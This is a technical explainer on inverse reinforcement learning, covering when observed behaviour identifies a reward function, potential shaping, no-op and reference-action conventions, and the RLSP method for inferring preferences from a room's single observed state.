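# What observed states reveal about a reward in inverse reinforcement learning

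## Inferring what someone wants from what they did

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent was trying to achieve from how it behaved. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each situation a number, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a high total. IRL starts from the behaviour and infers the reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the costs it was minimising. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which derives three procedures for finding a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

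In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) report that the largest published real-world application they know of estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. In other cases, there is very little evidence. Suppose a household robot enters a room where an unbroken vase stands on the shortest path across the floor. The owner, Alice, has been walking around there for some time, but the robot has seen none of it. Or suppose a program receives one snapshot of a simulated running machine, the "cheetah", balancing on its front leg. What can the robot conclude about Alice's reward, and the program about the cheetah's?

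Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that Alice probably cares about the vase, because she would probably have broken it by now if she did not mind breaking it. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* that a program with a simulator can work out how the cheetah must have launched itself into its pose, and can then reproduce the skill. Both inferences are plausible, but Alice may never have had a reason to walk near the vase, and the cheetah may be halfway through a fall.

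The vase matters because people who instruct robots leave most of what they want unsaid. Alice asks the robot to go to the purple door but doesn't mention keeping the vase intact, and a robot that maximises a reward has no reason to protect anything the reward omits. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves. This gives it a reason to hurry but no reason to avoid knocking over the wine cabinet. According to the paper, people forget to mention the cabinet because they have a great many preferences of this kind and the world already satisfies them. A blanket penalty on changing anything is a crude remedy, because it might lead a robot to go out and buy coffee to avoid disturbing the coffee maker. If the room contains information about which changes Alice would mind, the robot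 could avoid those and still make others.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard description of an agent acting over time is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function, and either a discount factor or a fixed number of steps.

A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. For the room, it might record where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. For the cheetah, it has to include each joint's velocity as well as its angle, because the same pose leads to different next poses at different velocities. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a description of the cheetah without velocities would not be Markov.

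A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. "Walk to the purple door along the carpet" becomes a policy for the room only when it specifies what to do from every square, including those not on the route. A policy for the cheetah maps joint angles and speeds to torques, the turning forces that motors apply at the joints.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so the agent maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a dish that the robot waiter serves ten steps from now counts for about a third of a dish served at once, so the robot hurries to serve it sooner. For a cheetah rewarded for speed, a fall five steps ahead carries 3% of its full weight at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 95% at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the cheetah will sprint recklessly at $\gamma = 0.5$. Shah et al. and Lindner et al. use a fixed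 horizon of $T$ steps and count every step equally, with no discount.

Both papers also use a state-only reward, which depends on the state but not on the action. Alice's reward might be minus one for every broken vase in the room. The cheetah's might be its forward speed, which is part of the state. A penalty for motor effort would not qualify, since torque is an action. In both papers, the reward is $r(s) = \theta^{T} f(s)$, where $f(s)$ is a list of features of the state, such as the number of broken vases, and $\theta$ is a list of weights. Learning the reward means finding $\theta$.

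The no-op action means doing nothing. A household robot that takes it stands still and leaves the vase intact, but a cheetah that takes it applies zero torque at every joint and falls over.

The IRL problem is to find an MDP's reward, given the rest of the MDP and some evidence of how an agent behaved in it. The evidence is usually a set of demonstrations, each a sequence of states and actions.

### Why the agent has to make mistakes

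The assumption that an agent acts optimally quickly fails on real data. An optimal policy nearly always picks a single action in each state, but Rawat and Rust point out that people in the same observed state choose differently. If Alice passes the vase on the left on Monday and on the right on Tuesday, any reward that makes the left route strictly better gives Tuesday's walk a probability of zero. One careless step is therefore enough to rule out the reward that Alice really has. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so no data can rule it out.

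The usual repair is a model in which the agent makes mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and carries on from there. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches optimal behaviour. Take two actions whose values differ by 1. At $\beta = 1$ the agent picks the better one 73% of the time, and at $\beta = 5$ more than 99% of the time. If the values differ by only 0.1, then at $\beta = 1$ the choice is close to a coin toss. Every reward now gives every possible walk some probability, so an observer can compare rewards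 by how probable they make the walks that Alice actually took.

"Carries on from there" hides a difference between papers. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, reserve the name Boltzmann-rational for the case where $Q$ assumes optimal behaviour from the next step on. Shah and colleagues and Lindner and colleagues use it for an agent whose later choices are noisy too, and whose value includes a bonus for randomness. With $\beta = 1$ their recursion is

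$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s') \mid s,a\big], \qquad V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible next states $s'$, each weighted by its probability $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)$ under the transition function $\mathcal{T}$. Skalse and colleagues call the resulting policy the maximal causal entropy policy.

Three arguments lead to an exponential rather than some other rising curve. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the principle of maximum entropy: among the probability distributions consistent with the data, choose the most spread-out one, because it minimises the expected loss against an adversary who picks the true distribution. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula for an agent that settles for a reward within some margin of the best,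 with a wider margin giving a lower $\beta$. Economists derive the same formula without assuming that the agent makes mistakes. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the agent always takes its best action, but the observer cannot see part of its reward. For example, Alice's shoes may have been muddy on Tuesday. If the hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution, the choices look exactly Boltzmann-rational to the observer.

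So the formula doesn't settle whether Alice made a mistake or had a reason. It also works badly when the model omits a steady pressure on someone's behavior. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. If the MDP includes the room but not Bob's job, months of mess would suggest that he doesn't mind it.

### Identifiability and estimation error

An observer inferring a reward can go wrong in two ways, and only one of them, estimation error, comes from a shortage of data. Suppose Alice passes the vase on the left with probability 0.7. An observer's estimate of that probability has a standard error of about 0.046 after 100 walks and about 0.005 after 10,000. Cao and colleagues note that the observed frequencies of each action in each state converge to the true policy, provided that every state keeps recurring.

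The other problem remains even when the observer knows the policy perfectly. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each step with an intact vase and 0 for each step with a broken one, while another gives 0 for intact and −1 for broken. The first describes someone who enjoys vases, and the second describes someone who dislikes shards. But the second reward is the first with 1 subtracted in every state. Over $n$ remaining steps, this lowers the value of every action by exactly $n$, so a factor of $\exp(-\beta n)$ appears in the numerator of the Boltzmann formula and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. The two people therefore choose each action with the same probability at every step. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that if two rewards have the same Boltzmann-rational policy, no algorithm that learns from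 such policies can distinguish them.

A reward is identifiable from some evidence if the evidence determines it, either exactly or up to stated changes that leave the evidence equally likely. In the vase example, an observer can at best identify the reward up to an added constant. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by treating the evidence as a function of the reward and grouping together all rewards for which the function has the same output. With unlimited data, a learner can find the right group but can't distinguish between the rewards in it. Potential shaping, a change to the reward built from a function of the state, also keeps a reward in its group, and it allows a much larger family of changes than adding a constant.

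This ambiguity is not always a problem. A robot that plans over a fixed number of steps will do the same thing under either vase reward, and Skalse and colleagues stress that an observer needs to know only as much about the reward as the intended use requires. But suppose a lamp in Alice's house is lit exactly when its switch is up. A reward for light and a reward for raised switches then produce identical behaviour. If the bulb fails, a robot with the first reward replaces it, while a robot with the second does nothing because the switch is still up. Rewards that are indistinguishable in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another, and a robot usually differs from the person it learned from in its starting state, abilities or task.

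### Four grades of evidence

How much of the reward an observer can identify depends on what the observer sees. The richest evidence is the full policy, which gives the probability of every action in every state, including what Alice would do in a room where the vase was already broken. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers direct access to the policy too strong an assumption for many settings. It contrasts this with recorded trajectories, which reveal the policy only in the states they visit. A long enough record can cover the remaining states if the agent can always get from any state to any other. A broken vase stays broken, so here the observer would need many separate records, each starting with an intact vase.

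An observer may also see a sequence of states without the actions. Video is a common example, since it shows where the body went but not which forces moved it. If the reward depends only on the state, the observer may lose little information this way. When two actions have the same effect on the state, the agent has no reason to prefer either, so failing to tell them apart hides nothing about the reward. If the reward penalized effort, the missing actions could matter a good deal.

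The long-run distribution of states contains even less information. It gives the share of time that the agent spends in each state once its behaviour has settled down, but not the order in which it visits them. Two cleaning robots that circle the same corridor in opposite directions spend equal time at every spot, so a distribution over positions cannot distinguish them unless it also includes velocities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses a related kind of long-run evidence. Among policies whose long-run averages of chosen features equal the expert's, it selects the one whose actions are most random.

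Skalse and colleagues justify this ordering by proving that if an observer can compute one kind of evidence from another, the computed kind is at least as ambiguous about the reward. Someone who knows the starting state and the transition function can compute the probabilities of state sequences from the policy, and the long-run shares from those probabilities. The sequence probabilities are therefore at least as ambiguous as the policy, and the long-run shares are at least as ambiguous as the sequence probabilities.

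The least an observer can see is a single state. Jeon and colleagues list this among the ways people leak information about what they want, and give the example of a row of shoes at an entrance, which somebody must have lined up. Shah and colleagues formalize the problem as inferring the reward from the rest of the MDP and the last state of a person's past trajectory, written $s_0$. To infer the reward, their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), considers the pasts that could have ended in $s_0$. The observer has only one draw from the distribution of states in which Alice's behaviour might have ended, and even the whole distribution could leave the reward ambiguous.

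Knowing how the world works partly makes up for this. Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows the transition function, because without it the robot could hardly tell which features of the room people had produced. Dust settles on a vase whatever Alice wants, so a dusty vase is no evidence that she likes dust. An intact vase on a busy route is evidence that she wants it unbroken, but only if the observer knows that a careless walker would have knocked it over.

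## Which rewards fit the same behaviour

In the best case, an observer knows Alice's full policy, the dynamics of her house, her discount factor and her noise level. How much of her reward can the observer then work out?

If Alice never makes mistakes, observing her reveals almost nothing about her reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits whatever she does, and so does a reward of 1 for her usual action in each state and 0 for everything else. Cao and colleagues describe Ng and Russell's method as choosing, from the rewards that fit, the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from its alternatives. This is a sensible way to choose, but it adds no evidence about which reward is Alice's.

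An Alice who makes mistakes reveals more. Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann formula gives

$$\ln \pi(a \mid s) - \ln \pi(a' \mid s) = \beta\,[\,Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\,]$$

If Alice passes the vase on the left with probability 0.7, then at $\beta = 1$ the left route is worth 0.85 more to her than the right. An optimal Alice would reveal only which route is better. Alice's noise also lets the observer reject the zero reward, which would make her choose each side half the time. But the 0.85 is in units of her noise, because doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward leaves the policy unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore sets the noise level to 1, and the examples below do the same.

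These are differences in value, which combines the reward for the current step with the rewards the action leads to later. Cao and colleagues count how many unknowns the policy leaves. A house with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each state.

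### Potential shaping

To see what the unknowns look like, strip the room down to two states, vase intact and vase broken. Alice has two actions, standing still and taking a shortcut through the spot where the vase stands. The shortcut breaks an intact vase, and nothing mends a broken one. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and consider two rewards:

- Under the mess reward, Alice loses 1 for every step she spends with a broken vase.
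- Under the guilt reward, she loses 9 when she breaks the vase and nothing afterwards.

Breaking the vase lowers Alice's discounted return by 9 under either reward, because a loss of 1 on every later step adds up to $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. With either reward, she takes the shortcut on 4% of the steps when the vase is intact, and chooses at random once it is broken. We therefore cannot tell from her policy whether she minds the shards or the act of breaking.

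The two rewards differ by potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential. On each step, pay the agent $\Phi(s)$ for the state it is in and charge it $\gamma\Phi(s')$ for the state it moves to. On average, the reward becomes

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \Phi(s')$$

After discounting, the amount added at each step cancels the amount subtracted at the step before. Over its whole life the agent gains $\Phi$ of its starting state whatever it does, so this gain can't influence its choices. Setting $\Phi$ to 10 for the broken state and 0 for the intact one turns the mess reward into the guilt reward. A step in the broken state now gives a reward of $-1 + 10 - 9 = 0$, and the shortcut gives $0 + 0 - 9 = -9$.

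Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies of every MDP unchanged. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the proof for a Boltzmann-rational agent, whose values with a discount satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

When $\tilde r$ replaces $r$, $Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and $V(s) + \Phi(s)$ solve these equations. The Q-value of every action in state $s$ changes by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, which cancels in the Boltzmann formula just as an added constant does.

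### The identifiability theorem

Shaping is also the only source of ambiguity. The Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ is the same as $\ln \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Substituting this into the equation for $Q$ gives

$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

If two rewards produce the same policy, they share the term $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$. They differ only by a shaping term whose potential is the difference between their value functions. So for known dynamics, discount and noise level, two state-action rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

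Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with establishing this in 2002 for the economists' version of the model. Cao and colleagues proved it for entropy-regularised MDPs in 2021. They also showed that substituting any function of the state for $V$ gives a reward that fits the policy. The 100 unknowns in the earlier count are the 100 values of $V$.

The simplest choice is $V = 0$, which makes the reward equal to $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$. In the vase room, Alice would then get −0.04 for standing still beside an intact vase and −3.18 for taking the shortcut. An agent with this reward can't change its future value by acting differently now, yet it behaves exactly like one that plans ahead. Cao and colleagues remark that many maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly assume the demonstrator is short-sighted in this way.

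Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this odd reward still ranks policies correctly, and by the correct margins, as long as the dynamics and the discount stay the same. It also predicts what the agent would do if some of its options were removed. For example, we can predict how Alice would behave with the shortcut roped off without knowing whether mess or guilt explains her behaviour. If the dynamics change, however, the rewards that fitted her old behaviour generally give different predictions.

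The ambiguity remains in larger problems. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to continuous states and actions, such as joint angles and torques. Because more than one reward fits the same behaviour, the statistical guarantees in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concern how well a learner reconstructs one of them, chosen by a least-squares rule.

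### Rewards that depend only on the state

The guilt reward punishes an action, so an observer who knew that Alice's reward was state-only could reject it. But different state-only rewards may still produce the same policy. If two do, then by the theorem they differ by $\Phi(s)$ minus $\gamma$ times the expected next potential. Neither the difference nor $\Phi(s)$ depends on the action, so for $\gamma > 0$ the expected next potential can't either. This gives the condition that Kang states and Cao and colleagues prove: the policy fixes a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when no non-constant potential has an expected next value that is the same for every action in each state.

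If a non-constant potential passes this test, it changes the reward by more than a constant. In the state with the highest potential, shaping adds at least $(1-\gamma)$ times that potential. In the state with the lowest potential, it adds at most $(1-\gamma)$ times that potential.

Cao and colleagues also state their version for $\gamma = 0$, but it does not hold in that case. An agent that ignores the future has no reason to prefer one action over another under a state-only reward, so it chooses at random regardless of the reward.

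In a deterministic world, an observer can check the condition on a graph of the states. Two states are linked if one action leads to the first and another action leads to the second from the same starting state. A potential that satisfies the condition must have equal values at linked states. The policy therefore determines the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. Cao and colleagues derived this while tightening a condition that Fu, Luo and Levine had proposed for adversarial IRL in 2018. In the vase room, standing still beside an intact vase leads to "intact" and the shortcut leads to "broken", so the two states are linked and the observer can recover the mess reward.

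The condition fails for a walker in a corridor that must move one square at every tick and turns back at the ends. From square 5 it can reach squares 4 and 6, and from square 6 it can reach squares 5 and 7, so links join even squares only to even squares and odd squares only to odd ones. A large bonus on every even square would never show in the walker's behaviour, because it spends every second tick on an even square whatever it does.

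The condition is harder to meet when transitions are random, because two actions with different distributions over next states can still give a potential the same average. Cao and colleagues show that the map test still applies if each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states.

### A no-op that holds every state

If the walker can also stand still, it can choose between squares 4, 5 and 6 from square 5. Because it can now choose between even and odd squares, a bonus on even squares shows in its behaviour: it lingers on them. In this corridor, one place to stop would be enough to reveal the bonus, such as an end wall that the walker can bump into without moving.

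The general case takes only a few lines. Suppose that in every state the no-op leaves the state unchanged. The expected next potential under the no-op is then simply the current potential, $\Phi(s)$. A potential that passes the test has the same expected next value under every action, so that value must be $\Phi(s)$ for all of them:

$$\sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \Phi(s') = \Phi(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

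In a deterministic world, this means that no transition can change the potential. The potential is therefore constant across any set of states connected by transitions, even one-way transitions such as a vase breaking. With $\gamma > 0$, the full policy then determines a state-only reward up to a constant. If the world consists of two rooms with no door between them, each room has its own constant.

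The observer can also calculate the reward directly. Under a state-only reward, standing still and moving to $s'$ earn the same now and differ only in where they lead. Comparing their probabilities gives

$$\ln \pi(a \mid s) - \ln \pi(\text{no-op} \mid s) = \gamma\,[\,V(s') - V(s)\,], \qquad r(s) = \ln \pi(\text{no-op} \mid s) + (1-\gamma)\,V(s)$$

The first equation gives the difference in value between neighbouring states, and the second turns values into rewards. In the vase room, Alice takes the shortcut with probability 0.041 and stands still with probability 0.959. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by −3.14, so the broken state is worth 3.49 less to her than the intact one. Once the vase is broken, she stands still half the time. By the second equation, the reward of the broken state is therefore $0.65 + 0.35 = 1$ lower than that of the intact one, which is the mess reward.

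Even with a no-op, the result can fail when actions have random outcomes. Suppose Alice can toss a coin onto wet glue, where it will stay, or keep it in her hand. If heads has a potential of 1, tails 0 and the untossed coin ½, then tossing and waiting both have an expected next potential of ½, so the observer can't detect the change this potential makes to her reward. Her behaviour shows only how the average value of heads and tails compares with the value of keeping the coin, not whether she loves heads and hates tails or cares about neither.

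The problem disappears in a finite world where she can get from any state to any other. In the state with the highest potential, the average potential of the next states must equal that highest value, so every possible next state must have it too. The same holds for the states after those, and so on, until every state has the same potential.

A no-op helps in another way when the agent plans over a fixed number of steps, as in the models of Shah and colleagues and Lindner and colleagues. The shaping terms no longer cancel completely, because no later step adds back the last amount subtracted. After $T$ steps, shaping has added $\Phi(s_0) - \gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ to the agent's return, where $s_0$ here means the starting state. The second term depends on the agent's final state.

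Cao and colleagues show that a finite horizon can be enough to determine even a state-action reward up to a constant, if the world is deterministic, the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows the reward for the final state. A horizon of $d + 1$ steps is long enough if the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within $d$ steps. If the agent can't stay there, two loops through the starting state are also sufficient when their lengths $R$ and $R'$ share no common factor, but the horizon guaranteed to be long enough grows to $d + RR'$. The observer also needs more evidence, because the policy changes as the end approaches and the observer must know it at every step.

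All of this assumes that the no-op leaves the state unchanged. Zero torque doesn't hold a cheetah still in mid-stride, so the derivation doesn't apply there, although other actions may still provide the links that the map test needs.

### Doing nothing as a reference action

Economists also use inaction to pin down rewards, but it works for a different reason. They choose a reference action in each state, often doing nothing or keeping the status quo, and set its reward to zero. This rules out shaping. For the reference action's reward to stay at zero, $\Phi(s)$ must equal $\gamma$ times the expected next potential under that action. The largest absolute value of $\Phi$ is then at most $\gamma$ times itself, so $\Phi$ is zero everywhere. The policy therefore determines every state-action reward exactly, with no unknown constant, even if the reference action changes the state.

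The method gives a misleading answer in the vase room. With the reward for standing still set to zero in both states, Alice's policy yields the guilt reward, which is −9 for taking the shortcut past an intact vase and zero for everything else. This happens even if her real reward is the mess reward, because the convention assumes that standing among shards is no worse than standing beside an intact vase. The convention also conflicts with a state-only reward. If a reward doesn't depend on the action and is zero for standing still in every state, it is zero everywhere.

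The error will go unnoticed as long as the room stays the same. But suppose the vase is replaced with a magnetic one whose pieces snap back together one step after it breaks. An Alice with the mess reward is now penalised for only one step of mess per break, and she takes the shortcut on 34% of the steps when the vase is whole. Under the guilt reward, she would still lose 9 for each break, and the predicted rate is 0.02%.

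Kang calls the convention "a normalization, not a restriction", because the model can still represent any pattern of choices. That is true of choices in the original room, but for predictions about a different room, the convention is an assumption about what Alice likes that her choices in the original room cannot test.

Sometimes the claim has independent support. In John Rust's model of bus maintenance, the reference action is replacing the engine, and the modeller specifies its payoff in advance. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that an outside option might reasonably have an immediate reward of zero. A reward of zero for leaving a patient untreated, whatever the patient's condition, would be much harder to defend.

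*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) develops a more flexible version, which fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy. In medicine, the modeller could set that average from records of how patients fared under standard care, rather than assuming a reward of zero. The paper also reports that DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on one reference action, recovers rewards less reliably when that action is rare in the data, because it has to run a regression on those few cases.

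A normalised reward may also be wrong because the model of behaviour is wrong. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits some reward, so the calculation produces a reward even for someone who isn't Boltzmann-rational.

### When the actions are hidden

If the observer has only a video of Alice, the most serious loss may be knowledge of the dynamics. Cao and colleagues estimate the dynamics by counting how often each action in each state leads to each next state, which requires seeing the actions.

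An observer who already knows the dynamics can infer much more from the observed states. Suppose Alice can cross the room carefully, briskly or recklessly, with a 0%, 10% or 20% chance of breaking the vase, and the observer sees only that she breaks it on 7% of crossings. If her reward is state-only, the three gaits differ in value only through the risk of breakage. Under the Boltzmann formula, the probability then falls by the same factor from careful to brisk as from brisk to reckless. Only a factor of 0.63 gives a 7% breakage rate, so she walks carefully on 49.5% of crossings, briskly on 31% and recklessly on 19.5%.

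The same reasoning works for any number of actions. With a state-only reward and known dynamics, the action probabilities in each state form an exponential family, whose averages determine the whole distribution. The frequencies of the next states are those averages, so an observer can recover the full policy from the video without seeing the actions.

If the reward can depend on the action, this no longer works. Alice might walk carefully 35% of the time, briskly 60% and recklessly 5%, which also breaks the vase on 7% of crossings. Walking carefully 60% of the time, briskly 10% and recklessly 30% gives the same rate. She may find brisk walking pleasant or tiring, and a record of whether the vase broke won't show which.

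### Watching the same agent in different environments

The mess reward and the guilt reward led to very different behaviour with the magnetic vase, so an observer who watches Alice with both vases can tell the two rewards apart without assuming anything about the value of standing still. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A single policy depends on both the reward for the current step and the value of what comes later, and changing the dynamics or the discount alters only how the future enters.

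Some ambiguity survives a second environment only if the same change to the reward counts as shaping in both. There would have to be two potentials, $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$, that satisfy

$$\Phi_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}_1(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi_1(s') = \Phi_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}_2(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi_2(s')$$

for every state and action. If only constant potentials do, the two policies together fix the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. They collect the equations in a matrix with two columns for each of the $n$ states, and the observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank $2n - 1$.

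They ran the test on randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and found the required rank of 35 for all 100 random seeds. They also tried two versions of a 100-square grid in which moves sometimes did not go as intended, with noise parameters of 0.2 and 0.4. The two experts' policies were enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

Observing policies for two discount factors in the same environment can also be enough. Rolland and colleagues prove that two such policies determine a state-action reward up to a constant under exactly the condition that lets one policy determine a state-only reward. The no-op argument therefore applies here too. In a connected deterministic world where the no-op leaves every state unchanged, a patient Alice and an impatient one would together reveal even a reward that depends on actions. With the original vase and $\gamma = 0.5$, for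 instance, she takes the shortcut 33% of the time under the mess reward, but still only 0.02% of the time under the guilt reward.

An observer would probably struggle to get this evidence from a person, because nobody can adjust a person's patience and a more patient neighbour may have a different reward. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount as known, because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions. Changes in the dynamics are easier to obtain. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent adapt as its environment changes, and mention simulated robots whose friction or mass an experimenter can vary.

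The two environments must also differ enough. If they are nearly the same, the equations may have a unique solution in principle but magnify small errors in the estimated policies and dynamics. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for errors in the dynamics. With 4 actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix must be more than about 2.5 times the error in the transition matrices.

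An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in a third environment may not need to recover the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with the first two environments gives an optimal policy in the third exactly when watching an expert there would not narrow the set of rewards further. In one case of their theorem, observations under two discount factors are enough to predict behaviour under any other, provided that some action leads to the same outcome whether it is taken before or after any other action. A no-op always meets this condition because it changes nothing, so having one helps here too. An observer who had watched Alice with her coin and glue at two levels of patience could therefore predict what she would do at a third, without knowing how she feels about heads.

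Rolland and colleagues tested both ideas on a standard 400-state model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. They observed the firm under two sizes of productivity shock, 0.02 and 0.04. The matrix had rank 552 instead of the 799 needed to determine the reward, because the firm has no influence over its productivity. Even so, every reward that fitted the observed behaviour gave an optimal policy when the shocks grew to 0.6.

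They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, remaining capital and new investment. This left only three weights to find, and the same two policies determined them exactly. Shah et al. and Lindner et al. also write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which can remove much of the ambiguity in the same way if the true reward is such a sum.

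## Estimating a reward from one observed state

The results above start from Alice's policy, or at least from a long record of what she did. A household robot on its first day can observe only the room's current state, $s_0$. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) calculates, for any given reward, how likely Alice was to leave the room in that state.

Shah and Krasheninnikov describe an ideal version of the method that would go through every possible reward, simulate what Alice would have done under each, and keep the rewards that lead to $s_0$. Few rewards will lead to $s_0$ if it takes effort to bring about, as an intact vase on a busy route does. But there are far too many rewards and possible pasts to check one by one, and much of RLSP's mathematics is there to avoid having to.

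### Adding up the possible pasts

Suppose Alice has been acting for $T$ steps when the robot arrives. She started in state $s_{-T}$, took action $a_{-T}$, and so on until her last action $a_{-1}$ led to $s_0$. The robot sees none of this except $s_0$, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{s_{-T},\,a_{-T},\,\dots,\,s_{-1},\,a_{-1}} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

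Here $\pi_t$ is Alice's Boltzmann-rational policy for a fixed horizon without discounting. It is the only factor that depends on the reward weights $\theta$.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) used an earlier form of this sum in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, where an observer sees only a summary of each path. In their example, the observer knows how long Alice's commute took and wants to infer what scenery she likes. They add up the probabilities of all the paths that could have produced the summary, and say the main difficulty is finding those paths and summing over them. Shah and colleagues treat their problem as the special case in which the summary is the last state.

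In the two-state vase room, the sum is short. Let $\theta$ be Alice's reward for each step with a broken vase, and suppose that the vase was intact when she started. Only one past leaves the vase intact, the one in which she stands still every time. With $x = 2e^{\theta}$, its probability works out as

$$p(\text{intact} \mid \theta) = \frac{2}{2 + x + x^2 + \dots + x^T}$$

For $T = 10$, this gives:

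| Reward per step with a broken vase | Probability that the vase is still intact |
|---|---|
| +1 | about 1 in 14 million |
| 0 | 0.1% |
| −1 | 43% |
| −2 | 84% |

The intact vase practically rules out the possibility that Alice enjoys broken vases, and it makes it very unlikely that she is indifferent to them. It is much weaker evidence of how strongly she objects to them, since an intact vase is only about twice as likely under a penalty of 2 as under a penalty of 1.

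Jeon and colleagues propose a different likelihood, which treats $s_0$ as a state Alice chose from the set of possible states. They score each state by the average reward of the pasts that end in it and put that score into the Boltzmann formula. This likelihood ignores how easily Alice could have ended up in each state by accident. If she has no preferences, it makes every state equally probable, so in the two-state room the vase has an even chance of surviving. Under RLSP, the chance is 1 in 1,024, because an indifferent Alice has ten opportunities to break the vase and takes each one half the time. Much of the evidence in an intact vase comes from how unlikely it is to survive an indifferent Alice, and an observer must sum over pasts to account for this.

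### The gradient

To find the weights that make $s_0$ most probable, RLSP starts from some guess and improves it by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly changing the weights in the direction that raises the probability fastest. Shah and colleagues show that this direction is an average over the possible pasts:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past} \mid s_0, \theta)\; \nabla_\theta \ln p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

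The last factor is the gradient that ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL would use if Alice had demonstrated that past. RLSP therefore treats every past that ends in $s_0$ as a demonstration and weights each one by its probability given $s_0$ and the current estimate of her reward.

In a deterministic world, the gradient for a single past equals the total of each feature along that past, minus the total the observer would expect from an Alice who had the current reward and started in the same state. In the two-state room with $T = 10$ and a first guess of $\theta = 0$, Alice would be indifferent and spend an average of 9 of the 11 time steps with a broken vase. The only past that fits the observed state has no such steps, so the gradient is −9 and the first update makes broken vases less rewarding.

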